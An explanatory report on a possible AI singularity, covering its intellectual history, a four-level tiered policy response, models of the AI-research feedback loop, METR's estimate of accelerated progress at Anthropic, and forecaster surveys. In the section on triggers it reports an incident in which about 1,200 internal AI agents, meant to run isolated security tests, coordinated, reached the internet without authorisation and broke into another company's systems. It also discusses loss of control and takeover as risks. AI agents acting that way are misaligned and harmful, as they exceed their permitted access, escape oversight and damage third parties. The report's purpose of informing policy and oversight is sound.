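# A tiered response to a possible AI singularity: how probable is probable enough, and how to act under uncertainty

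## What a singularity-type transition and a tiered response are

"The singularity" is a loose name for a possible future change in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, technical progress speeds up enormously, and human institutions struggle to keep pace. Some researchers think such a change could begin within a few years. Others think it unlikely, or doubt that anyone can forecast it. A tiered response is one way for governments and companies to plan despite that disagreement. They decide in advance on a series of measures, from mild to drastic, and what evidence would trigger each one.

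### Good's argument and the word "singularity"

The underlying argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

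In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) split the argument into three steps: AI about as intelligent as an average person will arrive; AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person will follow soon after; and AI that exceeds the most intelligent person by as much as that person exceeds a mouse will follow soon after that. He qualified each step with "absent defeaters", and counted disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention as defeaters. So someone can accept every step and still believe that people could stop the process. The argument also depends on intelligence being something one can compare across systems, which Chalmers granted is open to question. It also leaves open how much each machine would improve on the last. The improvements might keep shrinking, in which case the intelligence explosion would fizzle out.

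Good never used the word "singularity", as Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The mathematician John von Neumann used it in the 1950s, according to a colleague's recollection, for a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, later made it popular. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) describes the singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded" and considers the creation of greater-than-human intelligence its essence. Vinge expected it between 2005 and 2030.

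The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses "singularity" more broadly. In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil (2005) describes a period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he expects people to merge with their machines during it. He attributes this change to exponential growth across information technology, not only to superhuman AI. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts traces his date of about 2045 largely to an extrapolation of trends in computer hardware.

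These differences matter a lot for policy. Vinge's singularity is mainly a limit on what people can foresee, and a government cannot measure how close it is to the point where its own models fail. Kurzweil's is a trend in technology as a whole. Good proposed a mechanism, which outsiders can at least try to observe by tracking how much AI research AI systems do and whether the research is getting faster as a result.

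### The narrower modern sense

Current research mostly follows Good. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can replace human researchers to compress decades of development across science and technology into years or months.

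Those are two different events. AI could improve very quickly while medicine or energy did not, because even superhuman AI would have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators, as Chan and colleagues point out. In this report, an *intelligence explosion* is the proposed cause, in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds the next. A *singularity-type transition* is the change this might cause, in which AI-driven research speeds up so much that decades of technical progress fit into years or months.

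A third term, "recursive self-improvement", causes more confusion than the other two. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) applies it to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains quickly run out. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a critical essay, ties the term's current use to AI's growing ability to write code unsupervised, and cites Anthropic's statement that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code. That already counts as recursive self-improvement in Ord's broad sense, but it is not yet an intelligence explosion. A reader who treats the two terms as synonyms will wrongly think it is settled whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

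MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the speeds involved with a thought experiment that compresses the hundred years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. In this timeline, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier. The trouble arises because technology advances ten times faster while people still think, argue and hold meetings at the old speed.

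### Why nothing has to become infinite

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which some quantity becomes infinite within a finite time. According to an old argument, AI might produce one. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI systems as capable as humans then take over the design work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The infinite series adds up to four years, by which time speed has passed every finite limit.

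Chalmers replies that the laws of physics rule this out, but that speed and intelligence could still go far beyond the human level in a short time, so the name is "not altogether inappropriate". Kurzweil also expects growth rates to stay finite, and Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field believes in a real infinity. Researchers who use such equations generally expect them to fit for a while and then fail, much as a population can grow exponentially until it runs short of food. Ord also shows that a measurement can go to infinity without anything strange happening. For example, if an AI system reaches 100% accuracy on some set of tasks, its average time between errors becomes infinite.

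A singularity-type transition is a matter of degree, which somewhat weakens a common objection. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that history contains no true singularities, since institutions eventually absorbed the upheavals of writing, the printing press, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons. This is a fair reply to the strong version of the idea, which the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of it, describes as a fundamental discontinuity in human history, but a weaker one to the claim that decades of progress might fit into a few years. By Makrehchi's own account, societies took decades to adapt to the printing press, and a fast transition would not give them that long.

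### Three probabilities that people run together

Deciding how to respond to a possible singularity involves at least three probabilities, though people often talk about "the probability of the singularity" as if one number settled what to do. A person can be confident about one of them while knowing very little about the others.

The first probability is that the transition happens within a given period. The period must be stated because a 50% chance by 2030 calls for very different preparations from a 50% chance by 2100. The second is the probability that the transition, if it happens, ends in a catastrophe such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. This depends on whether developers can oversee systems more capable than they are, whether a small group could use such systems to seize power, and whether defences keep up with new weapons. The third is the probability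 that a particular measure, such as a mandatory pause, would reduce the harm.

Suppose that a forecaster puts the chance of a transition by 2035 at 50%, and the chance that it would end in catastrophe at 10%. Then the chance of a catastrophe by this route is

50% × 10% = 5%.

A colleague might accept the 50% and put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, which brings the product down to half a percent. The two of them agree completely about whether the transition is coming. They disagree tenfold about the danger, and it would be surprising if they wanted the same laws. (The 5% is also not the whole risk from AI, because AI could cause a catastrophe without any transition.)

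Two people who both put the risk at 5% can still disagree about whether a pause would help. One believes that it would halve the risk, a reduction of two and a half percentage points, while the other believes that it would achieve nothing because the work would simply move to another country.

Good and Vinge were about equally confident that ultraintelligent machines were coming, but they disagreed about the danger, and neither's position follows from when he expected the machines to arrive. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, and he welcomed the prospect. Barrat points out that Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early, and that people tend to leave out the condition in its famous line about the "last invention", which is that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to control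 it. (Good's longtime assistant told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.) Vinge was far more worried about the result and counted human extinction among the possibilities. Yet he put the third probability, that a ban would help, close to zero, because the competitive advantage was so great that a law would only ensure that someone else got there first.

### The parts of a tiered response framework

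A tiered response framework sets out in advance which measures apply at each level of evidence or danger. The main reason to decide this early is timing. Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking, and that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to build. Governments would therefore have to prepare these safeguards beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in.

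Any such plan starts with an *indicator*, a quantity that somebody tracks. One candidate is the speed of AI progress relative to its past rate. In a study commissioned by Anthropic, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that a year's improvement in the company's benchmark scores would previously have taken two years, which would put this indicator at about two. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. An indicator is of little use to a government that cannot check it, and Chan and colleagues warn that much of the relevant data will exist only inside the companies.

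A *trigger* is an indicator value or event that moves the response to another level, such as a reading of three that persists for six months. A framework could also name an escape by AI agents as a trigger, whatever the pace of research. In 2026, roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's internal AI agents, which were supposed to be completing cybersecurity tests in isolation, coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

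Each *level* is one step of the plan and has its own *measures*. Ord lists several measures that a legislature or company might adopt, including careful monitoring, a limit on how much capability may increase per month, and enforced pauses when AI reaches set capability thresholds.

Somebody also needs the *authority to act*. A trigger has no effect unless an official, a regulator or a company board already has the power to order the measures when the emergency begins. This is probably the most delicate part of the design. Chan and colleagues give the example of a badly drafted mechanism that lets a government slow down every company except its favourite.

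Finally, a tiered response needs *a way back down*. The plan should specify who lifts the measures, and on what evidence, if the indicator falls or the alarm turns out to have been false. Companies and legislators who expect every restriction to be permanent will resist the first one, even if they would have accepted it for six months.

### A four-level example

The four levels below are this report's running example, not any institution's policy. Most of the measures come from Chan and colleagues and from Ord, who offer them as options but do not arrange them into levels.

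| Level | What it means | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Measure and report | Companies report to government and outside auditors how much of their AI research AI performs, and how fast AI is progressing |
| Prepare | Build plans, staff and means of verification | Emergency plans, war games, tools for checking that companies or countries keep an agreement |
| Restrict | Limit the most advanced development | Caps on how far capabilities may rise in a given period, safety conditions for continuing, tests only on isolated networks |
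| Halt | Enforce a stop | A stop to the most advanced training and automated research, with powers to shut down that work inside data centres |

The drawbacks increase steeply from top to bottom. Watching takes some staff time and requires companies to give up some secrecy. Preparing costs more, though a trained staff and a tested emergency plan would be useful in other AI emergencies too. Restrictions slow products and research that people want, and they create powers that a government might abuse. A halt would postpone any benefits of faster progress, including medical cures that Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring forward by years or decades.

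Mistakes do more harm as the measures become more burdensome. A *false alarm* means escalating when no transition is coming, and a *miss* means failing to escalate when one is. A false alarm at the watch level creates some unnecessary paperwork, while one at the halt level could cause deaths by delaying treatments. A miss could be worse than either if the transition would have ended in catastrophe and the measure would have prevented it. So "how probable is probable enough?" has no single answer, because a probability that easily justifies reporting rules may be far too low to justify a halt.

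That leaves three questions. The first is how probable a singularity-type transition is, which depends on the strength of the feedback loop in AI research and on how far to trust forecasters. The second is how high the probability must be to justify each level of response, given what the measures cost and what they might prevent. The third and hardest is what to do if people can't agree on the probability, or even on a model for estimating it, which decision theorists call *deep uncertainty*. A government in that position still has to choose, because doing nothing is also a choice and puts it below the first level.

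## The feedback loop that could produce the transition, and how strong it is now

The probability of a singularity-type transition depends heavily on whether AI can speed up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. AI models already write code, run experiments and analyse results at the companies that build them, so some feedback loop exists, but its strength is much harder to establish. A strong loop would keep accelerating progress even without more people or chips, whereas a weak one would produce a limited speedup that levels off.

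### Once around the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop roughly as follows. An AI company gives its researchers a better model. The model does some of their work, which adds to the company's *research effort*, meaning the combined input of human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power they use for experiments. More research effort produces better algorithms, which let the company train a more capable model on the same hardware. The researchers then start using that model.

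Economists describe each link in such a chain with an *elasticity*, the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by 1%. This loop has three:

- The *return to research* is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. (Efficiency has tripled if a company needs only a third of the computing power to train an equally good model.) This number already allows for ideas becoming harder to find.
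- The *response of research effort to capability* is how much more research the company gets done when its models improve.
- The *response of capability to efficiency* is how much the models improve when the algorithms do.

Multiplying the three gives the strength of the loop: the percentage of extra research effort that eventually comes back from an extra 1%. The acceleration is self-sustaining if

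return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

Suppose the product is 0.6. An extra 1% of research effort returns 0.6%, which returns 0.36%, and so on, so the company's total gain levels off at 2.5%, including the original 1%. If the product is 1.2, the first 1% returns 1.2%, then 1.44%, then 1.73%, with each round larger than the last.

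### Two answers from one set of evidence

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Data from the research group Epoch AI imply that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. They define capability as the exponential of the index, which makes the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency about 6.5. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and chips have all roughly tripled each year.

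They have almost no direct evidence about the response of research effort to capability, so they work out how large it would have to be. The loop becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index adds about 15% to research effort. They then compare this with recent experience. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not found any clear benefit from AI in engineering. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. That works out at about 9% per point, so the strength of the loop is

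1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6.

For example, if algorithmic efficiency triples, the models gain about seven points and research effort rises by a factor of 1.9. But tripling efficiency again takes three times the research effort, so the company has to supply the remaining increase by hiring people and buying chips.

A different estimate of algorithmic progress reverses the answer. The tripling comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For the whole training process, Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold progress a year. At tenfold, with everything else unchanged, the return to research is about 2.1, and the strength of the loop is

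2.1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 1.2.

Tripling efficiency then takes 1.7 times the research effort, less than the 1.9 times that AI supplies. This second calculation is not in the paper, but it uses only the paper's numbers.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research | Strength of the loop | Extra research effort per index point needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 18% |
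| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 1.1 | 0.7 | 13% |
| 10-fold (whole process) | 2.1 | 1.2 | 7% |

The other inputs are just as uncertain. The fourfold gain is a self-report that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high, and it covers only labour, which is one part of research effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If so, research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, which lowers the return to research. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and recent models probably add more per point than earlier ones.

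The paper also suggests estimating the missing number by multiplying the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers by a factor for how much a smarter model is worth compared with more copies of the same model. Existing estimates put this factor between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach 15% per point, a company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI researchers if the factor is 0.3, and all of it if the factor is 0.15. No company publishes that share, which is probably the most useful number that outsiders lack.

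### The reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at nearly the same condition by treating improvements a bit like infections. An epidemic grows if each case causes more than one new case. Burtsev's reproduction number is

R = (fraction of the gain that survives × gain in research productivity) ÷ rate at which research gets harder,

and small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1.

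The "fraction that survives" is a useful addition because even a thousand good ideas a day from an AI system do nothing for the next model if they fail evaluation or wait months for human review. Full automation isn't required, because the fraction can be high while people still do a lot of the work, provided that they check and adopt the AI's contributions quickly.

Burtsev also considers several companies that learn from one another. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 alone, and each picks up improvements from the other at a strength of 0.4, their combined reproduction number is 1.1. That is above the threshold of 1, which neither company reaches alone. A regulator who checked each company separately would miss the self-sustaining loop they form together.

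### Software, chips and factories

The loop so far involves only software, but AI could also improve the hardware it runs on. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of the research group Forethought distinguish explosions by how much of the process AI improves. In a *software* intelligence explosion, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods while the chips stay the same. In an *AI-technology* explosion, AI also designs better chips. In a *full-stack* explosion, AI and robots also expand chip production, including the factories and equipment it requires.

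A software explosion could begin first and move fastest, because nothing physical has to be built, and it could happen largely inside one company. The broader types would need suppliers, construction and energy in many places, so they would be slower and far more visible to governments.

These loops reinforce one another because better models bring in revenue, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops add up, so a software loop of 0.6 would pass the threshold if the economic loops contributed another 0.4. But they expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly.

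### What could stop it

Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* is the best-known philosophical case that the loop will die out. One of his main arguments is that good ideas become harder to find. By the 2010s, doubling transistor density on a chip took about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues accept the general pattern. Economists have found it in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and studies suggest it holds in software too.

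But unlike better wheat, better AI does research on its own improvement, so the supply of research effort can grow along with the difficulty. The condition tests whether it grows fast enough, and Thorstad's argument can't settle that without numbers. The argument does show that people who expect an explosion need numbers too, since fizzling out has been the norm elsewhere.

Thorstad also argues that huge increases in computing power tend to produce only modest, steady improvements in performance, for example in chess and weather forecasting. The Epoch index follows this pattern, rising by a fixed number of points each time computing power multiplies by a given factor. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the strength of the loop does not depend on the scale used to measure capability. If a seven-point gain nearly doubles research effort, that near-doubling feeds the loop, even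 if seven points counts as a "small" gain in intelligence.

**Computing power for experiments.** Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A million brilliant AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. They could partly compensate by choosing better experiments, but the one study Cunningham and colleagues cite on how far labour can substitute for experimental computing power was inconclusive. A related worry is that some algorithms help only in very large models. If hardware stopped growing, improvements of this kind would eventually require more computing power than was available.

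Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of algorithms and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better algorithms and model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. If that also holds for the largest models, an AI that is very good at designing algorithms would improve the less important of the two. AI can also help to produce and filter data, though Cunningham and colleagues suspect that some of the gains from filtering are one-time gains.

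**Uneven progress.** Suppose training involves two necessary processes that each use half the computing power. If AI reduces what one of them uses to almost nothing, overall efficiency roughly doubles, then stops rising until somebody improves the other. Cunningham and colleagues think such "growth spurts" are likely because they expect AI to help most where it can check results easily.

Uneven progress is another reason an intelligence explosion might not spread quickly to medicine or energy. AI might become superb at mathematics, coding and optimising algorithms while improving slowly at messier work.

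**Time.** A better algorithm helps the next round of research only after someone has tested it, trained a model with it and put that model to work. Burtsev shows that this delay limits how fast the loop can run, however much research is done in the meantime. The maximum growth rate of an extra gain is the natural logarithm of R, divided by the delay. If R is 1.2 and the delay is six months, the gain doubles about every two years at best. If the delay falls to one month, it could double in under four months.

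A minimum delay also rules out a true vertical asymptote, because capability can rise only by a finite amount in each cycle. Equations that produce an infinite value usually assume instant feedback and a loop that never weakens. A singularity-type transition does not require infinite growth, though. Some improvements also avoid the longest delays. For example, a cheaper way to run an existing model helps researchers as soon as the company installs it.

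Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Burtsev's calculations include periods of strong amplification that fade as research within the existing approach gets harder. A short period could still matter a great deal to a government if capability changes enough before it ends.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Nobody outside the companies can measure most of these quantities, so METR's visit to Anthropic attracted much attention. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

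METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores have been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

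METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors played a part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, but is confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause. It reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers mentioned "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

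Anthropic's redactions, which removed most of METR's best evidence, cover its estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Those are close to the numbers the self-sustaining condition needs. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. So the public has a benchmark trend that outsiders can argue about, and an 80% that they have to take largely on trust. (Whether this pace crossed the early warning threshold discussed in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is a separate question about the company's policy.)

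The benchmark trend can be read in other ways. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concedes that a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress could explain the results from public models alone, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots METR's graph and finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well.

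The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a more serious challenge in a comment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain that change. Anthropic's models show no such speedup in 2024 but do show a similar one in late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit a year later. If AI assistance had added a second doubling on top of the first, one might expect the frontier as a whole to have sped up twice, but it has not.

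Epoch AI's own tests give this reading some support. *Have AI capabilities accelerated* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI progress since 2023 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best fit across those three was two straight lines, one for non-reasoning models and one two to three times as steep for reasoning models, with a one-off jump between them. Other accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

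METR's view deserves some extra weight because METR had inside access to Anthropic and nostalgebraist did not. But the reasons for the 80% figure are secret, so the late arrival of reasoning training could still explain at least part of the doubling.

### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers that if AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

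1. Capability depends on algorithms and on training computing power. Only the algorithms have sped up, so they must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
2. Algorithmic progress depends in turn on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must be working 4 to 9 times as fast.
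3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes more and more help from AI, and after several months the necessary speed-up might be about tenfold.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, and stresses how large a tenfold speed-up would be. It would be like giving each researcher ten working days for every day that passes.

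The result depends heavily on the starting point. Starting from METR's 1.4 for all developers instead of a doubling gives 1.6 to 1.8 after the first step and a labour speed-up of only about 2.6 to 3.2 after the second.

Cotra also assumes that computing power for experiments kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to buy them more computing power. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, in which labour has a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. If both inputs rise to 2.5 times what they would otherwise have been, algorithmic progress also runs 2.5 times as fast, with a labour speed-up of 2.5 instead of about six. Tadepalli estimates that such purchases bring AI's share of the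 acceleration below 50%. METR's finding about *training* computing power does not rule this out, because experiments use a separate part of the budget.

A third assumption has the opposite effect. The square-root rule assumes that extra labour can make up for scarce chips indefinitely. If researchers can't do much without more experiments, even a tenfold speed-up might not double progress. In that case, either the speed-up is even larger or something else caused the doubling.

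The agreement with the staff's own reports is only weak support. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Staff reported a fourfold gain in spring 2026, but in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as everyone working four times as fast. Greenblatt had also expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. METR's estimate is well above that, so the sceptics have had to revise their views too.

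Cotra is probably right that researchers have sped up by more than the headline figure. The public evidence is consistent with a speedup of anywhere from threefold to tenfold.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the *pretraining loss* of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the logarithm of the loss, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

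This does not mean that OpenAI's models are becoming useful seven times as fast. Loss covers only the first stage of training and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). GPT-4o and o3, for example, had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

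Broader capability indexes do not show the same break in OpenAI's progress. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR, which is that models differ in how well they turn longer answers into better results. METR calls this a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note proposing it less thoroughly than its usual reports.

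There is also an ordinary explanation for the break. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem, and then benefited all at once from two years of human research and unused computing power. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition together. If gw is right, the steep trend mostly reflects catching up and should flatten. Results from a few more models would do much to settle whether it does.

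### What a doubling implies for the threshold

Progress could stay at twice its old speed indefinitely without the loop ever becoming self-sustaining. When the strength of the loop is below 1, the successive rounds of extra research add up to a fixed multiple. If staff and hardware keep growing as before, algorithmic progress eventually runs faster than it would without the loop by a factor of at least

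1 ÷ (1 − strength of the loop).

A strength of 0.5 therefore doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, 0.6 makes it 2.5 times as fast, and two-thirds makes it three times as fast. Those last two are the speeds that Cotra infers from METR's doubling. So METR's result fits quite comfortably with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of about 0.6, and nobody has to suppose that the threshold is behind us. (The two are less independent than they look. Cunningham works at METR, and both rely on versions of the same index.)

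The doubling is also compatible with a loop that has just passed the threshold of 1. In Burtsev's model, amplification starts slowly near the threshold and at first looks like any other acceleration, while money and people can produce fast progress without amplification. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is "neither necessary nor sufficient" evidence that the threshold has been crossed. Telling the two cases apart would require seeing whether the pace keeps rising when growth in staff and computing power does not, but METR had only about a year of data since the break.

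The gain reported by staff rose from fourfold in spring 2026 to about twelvefold in early November. By dprkay's reading of METR's graph, Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year, or roughly 17 points over those seven months. The gain per point is then about 7%, slightly less than the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated for the earlier period. This is some evidence against a loop that is rapidly gaining strength, but it compares one set of impressions with another and could easily be off by half.

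Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Compounding requires a loop strength that is above 1 or soon rises above it. If the strength stays at 0.6, Anthropic would keep making about two years of progress every year, which is fast enough to strain any regulator but would not by itself compress decades of progress into months. The public evidence slightly favours 0.6, but a single disputed estimate of algorithmic progress is enough to reverse that conclusion.

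## What forecasters say the probability is, and how well they have done

The evidence about the feedback loop fits both a limited speedup and a self-sustaining one, so it does not give a probability by itself. Probability estimates come instead from surveys of researchers, forecasting tournaments and models. For an AI catastrophe, they range from less than one in a million to about one half. Forecasters do disagree a great deal, but many of them have also answered different questions.

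### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey drew responses from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that their combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

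That forecast combines the answers of many researchers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2035, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2110. Analysts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and combined the curves. Both steps required judgement, because many curves fit three points and there are several reasonable ways to combine the curves.

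The method of combining forecasts matters most when forecasters disagree by large factors. Suppose that five forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.4%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 12.3%, the median is 1%, and the geometric mean (the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together) is about 1.8%. Someone who thinks that each forecaster is equally likely to be right should use the mean, although the 50% forecast contributes 10 of its 12.3 percentage points. The median is much less sensitive to one extreme forecast, but it also ignores how high the highest forecasts are.

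AI Impacts also asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this version of the question, one of several. The median answer among the 1,321 researchers who responded to it was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. The question has no deadline and does not mention an intelligence explosion, so a researcher who fears a gradual loss of control over two centuries could give the same 5% answer as one who fears a sudden takeover in 2030.

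Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. When researchers put a similar question to the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the mean answer was 50.5%. The wording and answer options differed slightly, but the main reason for the high mean is probably that people who attend such an event are unusually worried about AI risk.

AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers again in December 2024, and one of their forecasts has already proved far too late. The median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

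Other surveys measure researchers' worries or preferences rather than their probability estimates. A team at University College London surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers, and Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says the results suggest that they are not. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5%, since a researcher can accept that estimate and still worry more about fraud or job losses. In a survey from November 2026, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. That preference depends on the downsides of a slowdown as well as on the probability of a catastrophe.

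### The 2022 tournament

A tournament gives forecasters more time than a survey does and a reason to be careful. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record on earlier forecasting questions, for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages over four months, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

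At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Individual answers varied far more. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) calculated that the middle 90% ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven answers of exactly zero.

The format of the question can change the answer enormously. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, cites a separate survey of 912 college graduates by the same institute. Asked for a percentage, the median respondent put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 2%. In a follow-up, the institute first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to fill in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

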